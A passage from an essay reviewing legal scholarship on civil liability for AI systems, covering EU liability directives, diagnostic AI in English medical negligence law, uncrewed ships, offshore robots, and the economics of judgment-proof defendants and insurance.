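The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove without changing each country's definition of it. Suppose the man suspected that the manufacturer had not tested the update. He would first ask for the test records. If the manufacturer refused, a court could order it to disclose them, provided he had enough evidence to make his claim plausible and the robot was high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI. If the manufacturer disobeyed the order, the court would presume that the manufacturer had breached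 its duty of care unless it proved otherwise.

A presumption of causation would then help him connect the poor testing to the robot's behaviour. He would have to establish that the manufacturer had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, that the breach had probably influenced what the robot did, and that the robot's behaviour had injured him. The court would then presume that the breach had caused the behaviour, so he would not have to trace the cause through the software. If the robot was not high-risk, the presumption would apply only where the court thought this causal link excessively difficult to prove.

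A manufacturer that tested the update properly and still missed the fault would not be liable under this directive, and neither would a delivery company that had monitored its robots. In *The European AI Liability Directives*, Hacker (2022) called the Commission's approach "half-hearted" and stressed how closely the liability proposals depended on the AI Act.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal. According to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across member states. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that Poland, which then held the presidency of the EU's Council of governments, had wanted to continue the work.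 The withdrawal became official in October 2025 with a notice in the EU's Official Journal.

Virkkunen's argument is a strange reason to have no law at all, since national fault rules are even more fragmented without the directive. It makes more sense as an argument for a regulation, which Parliament had asked for in 2020. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, takes that view of fragmentation and recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator.

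### The revised Product Liability Directive

The Commission's other draft became Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 directive. It is the one that would help the man most. Software is now expressly a product, whether it arrives inside a robot or over the internet, except for free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. (The robot is an easy case. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* takes up the harder question of chatbots and social media.)

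Under the directive, a manufacturer has a defence if the defect arose after supply, unless the defect comes from an update under its control. The robot's manufacturer wrote and sent the update, so it loses that defence. It would also lose the defence if it had failed to send an update that the robot needed to remain safe. If the delivery company had substantially modified the robot without the manufacturer's involvement, the company would count as a manufacturer.

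The man still has to prove the defect, his injury and the causal link between them, but he gets more help than under the old rules. If his claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume that the robot was defective if the manufacturer withholds that evidence, if the robot did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such injuries, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. Driving into a crouching man in broad daylight might well be an obvious malfunction. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it.

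The directive keeps the state-of-the-art defence, but member states may remove it. Where it remains, the manufacturer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect, even while the manufacturer still controlled the robot's software. The directive does not cap compensation, and it creates no claim against the delivery company merely for using the robot.

| Regime | Who pays | What the man must prove | Main defences |
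|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's 2020 draft, high-risk robot | Delivery company, up to a cap | The robot caused the injury | Force majeure; his own fault |
| Parliament's 2020 draft, other robot | Delivery company | The robot caused the injury | Proof of proper care; force majeure; his own fault |
| AI Liability Directive proposal, withdrawn | Whichever company was at fault | Fault and injury, with help on evidence and causation | Disproving the presumptions; national defences |
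| Directive 2024/2853 | Manufacturer and certain suppliers | Defect, injury and causation, with presumptions | Disproving the presumptions; state of the art, where kept; his own fault |

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date. A robot the company bought in 2025 would normally remain under the old rules, even if the faulty update arrived in 2027. The man could argue that the update changed the robot so substantially that it became a new product. It also matters whether his country has met the deadline, because a directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. If the country was late, he would have to ask the court to interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

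### How the four chapters have aged

De Bruyne and Dheu's chapter has probably dated most. Its title refers to "current proposals", which in October 2023 presumably meant the Commission's two drafts. One has since been abandoned, and lawmakers amended the other before adopting it. Morgan could now support his call for UK reform with a directive rather than a draft.

The Commission's approach had already displaced Parliament's 2020 scheme when chapter 5 appeared. But Bertolini's study has revived the idea of strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, which makes Sousa Antunes's objection to dividing systems by risk relevant again. Sousa Antunes had meanwhile extended his criticism to the newer drafts in *Non-contractual liability applicable to artificial intelligence* (2023), which argues that adjusting the existing fault-based rules is not enough.

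Palmerini's chapter compares existing liability regimes with the European proposals, so part of it must have dated too. Its suggestion to use data protection law as a stopgap until there is a specific law on algorithmic torts has held up better. If the delivery company mishandled the robot's video of the man lying on the pavement, he could not use the new directive, which covers medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of personal data but not invasion of privacy on its own. The Commission's withdrawal also makes a specific law on algorithmic torts look more distant.

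The proposals affect Menyhárd's subject least. The new directive leaves in place national liability rules that don't depend on a product being defective. If the man wants to sue the delivery company for sending the robot out, he still has to argue under the national rules on hazardous activities, custody or helpers.

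## Accidents in medicine, at sea and in the oil industry, and defendants who cannot pay

The man with the broken hip had no connection with either company before the accident, but a patient or an oil worker usually has some connection with the people they might sue. Shipping has collision rules that long predate computers. In these industries, general tort law works alongside professional standards, contracts and maritime conventions, which change who pays and how much.

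### A doctor with a diagnostic system

Suppose a radiologist in an English hospital examines a chest scan with the help of an AI system. The system classifies a shadow on the lung as harmless, the radiologist agrees, and a cancer goes untreated for six months. The abstract of chapter 7, by Buğra and Çelebi, lists the difficulties they discuss: finding the root cause of a misdiagnosis, the standard of care, the patient's informed consent, and how liability insurance affects safety and compensation. The abstract does not give their answers, but English law already has rules on each point.

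In English law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same (*Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, 1957). Since *Bolitho* (1997), a court can reject that body's opinion if it has no logical basis. The radiologist therefore needs other radiologists to testify that relying on the system for this kind of scan was reasonable. Such testimony will be harder to get if the shadow was obvious, or if the hospital was using the system on patients unlike those in its trials.

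If the system flagged the shadow and the radiologist overruled it, the same test applies. The machine's better average score does not by itself show that the radiologist was negligent, because the radiologist may have known something about this patient that the system had no data on, such as an old tuberculosis scar. But once most radiologists treat an alert as a reason to look again, one who dismisses it without a reason will struggle to find colleagues to defend the decision. Abbott would hold drivers to the machine's standard as soon as the machine was safer and practical to use, whereas under *Bolam* the standard changes only after the medical profession changes its practice.

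Until it does, responsible radiologists may disagree about how far to trust the system, and a doctor might escape liability whether relying on it or not, so the patient could lose despite having a human to sue. Morgan's statutory vicarious liability would not clearly help, because the doctor made the final decision and a court would have to work out whether the doctor or the system had done wrong.

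Even a patient who proves negligence may lose the claim. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligent delay reduced a cancer patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords dismissed the claim because the patient would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment.

The hospital is vicariously liable if its radiologist was negligent, and it may itself be at fault if it bought an unsuitable system or did not train its staff. The producer may be liable if the system was defective. The patient might also complain that nobody told her about the AI. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors must take reasonable care to inform patients of material risks and reasonable alternatives. The patient would have to show that she would have chosen differently and avoided the harm, which is difficult if the software was only one step in reading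 a scan.

Civil law countries often treat the relationship between doctor and patient as a contract. Turan Başara (2025), in *Delegating the Obligation to Perform Arising from Treatment Contracts*, starts from the accepted view that doctors must provide treatment personally but may delegate some medical tasks. The article then considers AI systems in terms of two kinds of helper, auxiliary persons and sub-agents. Under Turkish law, a doctor is liable for an auxiliary's mistakes, but a doctor entitled to appoint a sub-agent is generally responsible only for choosing and instructing the sub-agent carefully.

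British doctors must have insurance or some other indemnity, and state schemes cover most NHS treatment. This cover pays only when the doctor or hospital is legally liable, so the patient normally gets nothing from it if the radiologist was not negligent. If a clinic modified a diagnostic system, its malpractice policy might not cover its liability as a producer. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme pays for treatment injuries without proof of negligence, so the patient would not have to show whether the doctor should have trusted the machine.

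### A collision with no crew on board

Simon Baughen's chapter on unmanned cargo ships is behind the paywall. Baughen (2019), in *Who is the Master Now*, earlier discussed the regulatory and contractual challenges of such ships. *Remote Controlled and Autonomous Shipping*, by Baughen's Swansea University colleagues Soyer, Tettenborn and Leloudas, gives the fullest open account of the English liability rules. Baughen attended their workshop on a draft in October 2021, but the conclusions are theirs.

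They imagine a British container ship, the *Albion*, sailing from Hull to Plymouth. A control centre in Swansea directs the ship, which navigates itself if the connection fails. Suppose the *Albion* hits a fishing boat.

Liability for collisions at sea generally depends on fault, and if nobody was at fault, each side bears its own losses. The owner of an ordinary ship is vicariously liable when a crew member fails to keep a proper look-out. But when a ship is controlled remotely by an independent contractor, the person keeping look-out works for the contractor, and an owner is not normally liable for a contractor's negligence. Soyer and colleagues call this "an indefensible anomaly" and would make the owner liable for negligence by the control centre's staff.

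Unlike in the gap Morgan describes, a human was careless here, and the shipowner is not liable only because that person works for another company. If the owner ran the control centre itself, it would be liable in the usual way. A statute on vicarious liability for machines would therefore not close this gap.

The owner of the fishing boat can still sue the control centre, which has to keep a remote look-out, train its staff and test its equipment. The centre probably also has to monitor the ship while it sails itself and take over in an emergency. In *Unmanned ships and fault as the basis of shipowner's liability*, Collin (2021) writes that blaming a remote crew will sometimes be drastically harder than blaming a crew on board, even if the shipowner tries to keep the ship under constant human control. One likely reason is that a controller sees only what the sensors and the connection provide,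 so an apparent human mistake may turn out to be an equipment failure.

If faulty navigation equipment caused the collision, its producer may be strictly liable under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 for deaths and injuries. But the Act does not cover damage to a commercial fishing boat, because it protects only property intended for private use. If the *Albion* had hit the quay instead of the boat, however, an 1847 statute would have made the registered owner pay for the damage without proof of fault.

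The international collision regulations were also written for crews. Their rules on overtaking and crossing suit a computer quite well, but their requirement of a proper look-out assumes that people are on board. Soyer and colleagues would redefine it as the look-out that a reasonable controller could keep with the correct sensors. As far as practicable, it should cover at least what a crew on board would have seen. That would protect other vessels much as tech-impartiality requires. Local rules were a more immediate obstacle for the *Albion*. When the Swansea report appeared, the Humber byelaws required at least two people on board a vessel under way, so the ship could not lawfully have left Hull.

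The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, now has a safety code for such vessels. It began work on the subject in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) reports that the organisation adopted the code in May 2026 and that it took effect for cargo ships, on a voluntary basis, on 1 July. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 that would take effect on 1 January 2032. Its safety committee planned to set up a working group in December 2026 to prepare for a period of gathering experience with the voluntary code.

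Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even from ashore. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, finds that an advanced draft of the code contradicts itself by defining autonomous ships as ones that operate without human assistance and then requiring human oversight. This inconsistency helps the owner of the fishing boat because it leaves a person whose conduct a court can examine. But the master in Swansea may have had no realistic chance to intervene, and Morgan objects to blaming the supervisors of cars for the same reason. The master's responsibility for safety also does not determine who pays. If the control centre employs the master, the shipowner can still argue that the mistake was a contractor's.

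### Limits on shipowners' liability

Even a shipowner who is liable may not have to pay in full. The United Kingdom is party to a convention that lets owners, charterers and operators limit their liability according to the size of the ship. For a ship of 10,000 tons, the limit for all property claims from one incident is about 6.3 million special drawing rights, an International Monetary Fund unit worth a little over a pound in recent years. If the claims exceed the limit, the claimants share the limited amount. Claims for death and injury have a separate, higher limit.

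An owner loses this protection only by personally causing the loss, either intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that such a loss would probably result. Soyer and colleagues think this would be virtually impossible to prove after a software error. Even failing to install updates would usually not count as reckless. They would read "operator" in the convention to include the control centre, so that it could limit its liability too. Software producers cannot limit theirs, so a company that supplied one component might owe more than the owner of the whole ship. Soyer and colleagues consider extending the limits to producers a political decision. Insurers benefit from limits because they can calculate the most that an accident will cost them, but an extension would leave more of the loss with the fishing boat.

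Unlike the pedestrian hit by a taxi, a maritime claimant has the right to have the ship arrested as security for the claim. It is unclear whether that right applies when the negligence was that of a separate control centre. Soyer and colleagues want legislation to confirm that it does. Otherwise the fishing boat's owner could have a good claim against a company with few assets beyond its computers, but no right to arrest the ship that did the damage.

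Owners of cargo on the *Albion* are in a different position because they have a contract. Under the widely used Hague-Visby Rules, the carrier is liable if the control centre lets a cargo of wheat overheat, but not if the centre makes a navigational mistake. The cargo owner might then sue the centre in tort for the navigational mistake. Soyer and colleagues would block such a claim by giving the centre the carrier's defences.

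### A robot on an oil platform

Contracts are even more important offshore. Suppose an inspection robot supplied by a contractor falls down a stairway on a North Sea platform and breaks a valve. The gas leak injures one of the contractor's technicians and stops production. Noussia and Glynou (2023) ask, in the abstract of chapter 10, *Robotics regulation and liability issues concerning robotic technologies*, whether the designer, producer, commissioner or user is responsible for such a system's inappropriate actions. They are particularly interested in the decommissioning of old infrastructure, which often takes robots into unknown and unstructured environments. It is hard to decide how safely a robot should have behaved in a place nobody had been able to map.

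Offshore robots still did limited work in 2025. In Maritime Magazines' *Patrolling robots take their next steps offshore*, Marc Dassler, the head of the software company Energy Robotics, mentions "a couple of offshore deployments". He wants people to trust patrolling robots before the robots start pulling levers and pressing buttons, which he says is already technically possible.

British regulation mostly leaves the platform operator responsible, whatever equipment it uses. The Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996, for example, require pipeline operators to keep their pipelines in good repair. A page from the University of York points out that the regulations don't require a human to do the maintenance, so robots are lawful. An operator who uses a robot has the same duty. Offshore installations also need a safety case, a document that identifies the major hazards and explains how the operator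 controls them. The regulator has to accept it before the installation can operate. Britain introduced this system after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

Contracts then divide much of the loss. Under the "knock-for-knock" clauses common in the industry, each company pays for injuries to its own people and damage to its own property, regardless of who was at fault. The platform operator would pay to repair its own valve, even if the contractor's robot was badly designed. The contractor would pay for the robot and for its technician's injuries. The question in Noussia and Glynou's abstract may hardly matter between these two companies, but it matters more for a software developer outside the contracts, whom the operator could sue in negligence.

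These clauses are cheap to administer because each company can insure people and property it already knows about, and nobody has to investigate the robot's software to decide who repairs the valve. But under them, a supplier does not pay for much of the damage its robots do.

The technician can still claim in tort. Under a British statute of 1969, if an employer provides equipment that injures an employee because of a defect that is a third party's fault, the law treats the employer as negligent too. The technician could therefore sue the contractor for a manufacturer's careless programming, but would have to prove the carelessness. The indemnities between the companies then determine who bears the cost. After Piper Alpha, the operator settled with the victims and their families, and in 2002 the House of Lords allowed it to recover the money from the contractors who had employed the victims,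 even though insurers had already reimbursed it.

### The judgment-proof problem

An indemnity or a court judgment is worth only what the company that owes it can pay. Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. One serious accident offshore might put a small robotics company in this position.

Chapter 8, by Mitja Kovac of the University of Ljubljana, has the same subtitle as Kovac's 2020 book *Judgement-Proof Robots and Artificial Intelligence*. The chapter is not openly available, but the abstract and notes of Kovac's 2021 article *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* set out the argument. The article draws heavily on the American economist Steven Shavell, who showed that a defendant's lack of assets affects the prevention of accidents as well as compensation for them.

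Suppose a company spends x on care, which reduces the probability p(x) of an accident that would cause harm h. If the company is strictly liable and can pay in full, it will choose x to minimise the sum of its spending on care and its expected damages, x + p(x)h. It stops when another pound spent on care would save only a pound in expected damages, which is when −p′(x)h = 1. This is also the best level of care for society, because the company bears the full cost of the accident.

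If the company's assets, y, are less than h, it cannot lose more than y. It therefore minimises x + p(x)y and spends less.

The numbers below are invented for illustration, using p(x) = 1/(1 + x) and h = 100. The company's best choice of x is then one less than the square root of the most it can lose.

| Most the company can lose | Spending on care | Probability of an accident | Care plus expected harm |
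|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 10% | 19 |
| 25 | 4 | 20% | 24 |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 51 |

With assets of 25, the company spends 4 instead of 9, and the probability of an accident doubles from 10% to 20%. Spending the other 5 would reduce expected harm by 10, but the company's expected loss would fall by only 2.5. If the accident happens, the victims recover at most a quarter of their losses.

Kovac notes that money spent on care is no longer available to pay damages, so the company risks only y − x. This makes care slightly cheaper for a company that might lose everything anyway. In the example, it would spend about 4.1 on care instead of 4, which is too small a difference to change the conclusion.

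The same calculation applies to a rich shipowner with limited liability. If the harm is 100 and the law caps damages at 25, the owner has the same reason to take too little care as a company that has only 25. The owner also risks losing its own ship, which gives it another reason to be careful, but that reason is weaker when its ship is large and likely to hit a small one.

### Insurance, regulation and legal personality

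Compulsory insurance is the obvious remedy, and it works well for motorists. If the insurer can see how careful the company is and charges a premium equal to the expected harm, the company has to consider the full 100 again and spends 9 on care. With a premium of 10, its total cost is 19. Without insurance, care and its expected loss would together cost it only 9, so it would not buy full cover voluntarily.

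The weakness of insurance, which Kovac takes from Shavell, is that insurers may not be able to monitor how careful a company is. If the premium doesn't depend on how much the company spends on care, a fully insured company gains nothing financially from being careful. It may then take even less care than an uninsured company, which has its 25 to lose. Insurance still discourages companies from running too many risky machines, because they pay a premium for them. Insurers can make the company pay the first part of each claim, but a company with few assets cannot pay much.

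This problem will be more serious in some cases than in others. An insurer can check whether a ship has the latest software and compare the accident records of two fleets of taxis. Judging whether a developer had tested a new system properly would be much harder, especially if the system had no accident record. Even then, insurance would pay victims up to the policy limit, which is a strong reason to require it whatever its effect on safety.

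Kovac argues for controlling hazardous activities through efficient safety regulation in advance. A regulator can require the company to spend 9 on care before anybody is hurt, and the company's lack of assets does not affect that requirement. Regulation also avoids making data providers or software engineers pay what the company cannot. Kovac thinks such liability could deter them too much and hamper innovation.

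But the regulator has to know that 9 is the right amount. Kovac is concerned with AI that evolves in ways its designers did not intend, and a regulator may not foresee those hazards any better than the designers. It could still require a precaution such as a reliable off switch without knowing what will go wrong. For more specific precautions, liability has an advantage because it gives a company with enough to lose a reason to look for dangers the regulator has missed.

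*Liability for AI Agents*, an American law-and-economics article, takes the less drastic view that AI largely resembles traditional products, although its complexity and opacity justify specific changes to existing liability law. It also points out that much of the benefit of AI may go to people who don't pay for it. This complicates the simple model, because a developer who paid for all the harm but received only part of the benefit might develop too little AI.

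Kovac also opposes a separate legal personality for AI and would keep it within existing legal categories. The last row of the table illustrates a possible reason. If a company could put its robot into a legal person with assets of only 4, and victims could not claim against the company's own assets, it would spend 1 on care and the robot would have an even chance of causing an accident. Sousa Antunes's properly funded version would avoid this if the fund covered the full harm and the company had to contribute more when it took less care. The law would then have to decide how much money each robot needed, and it could impose the same requirement directly on the company. British offshore licensing similarly requires oil companies to show that they can cover the liabilities their operations might create.
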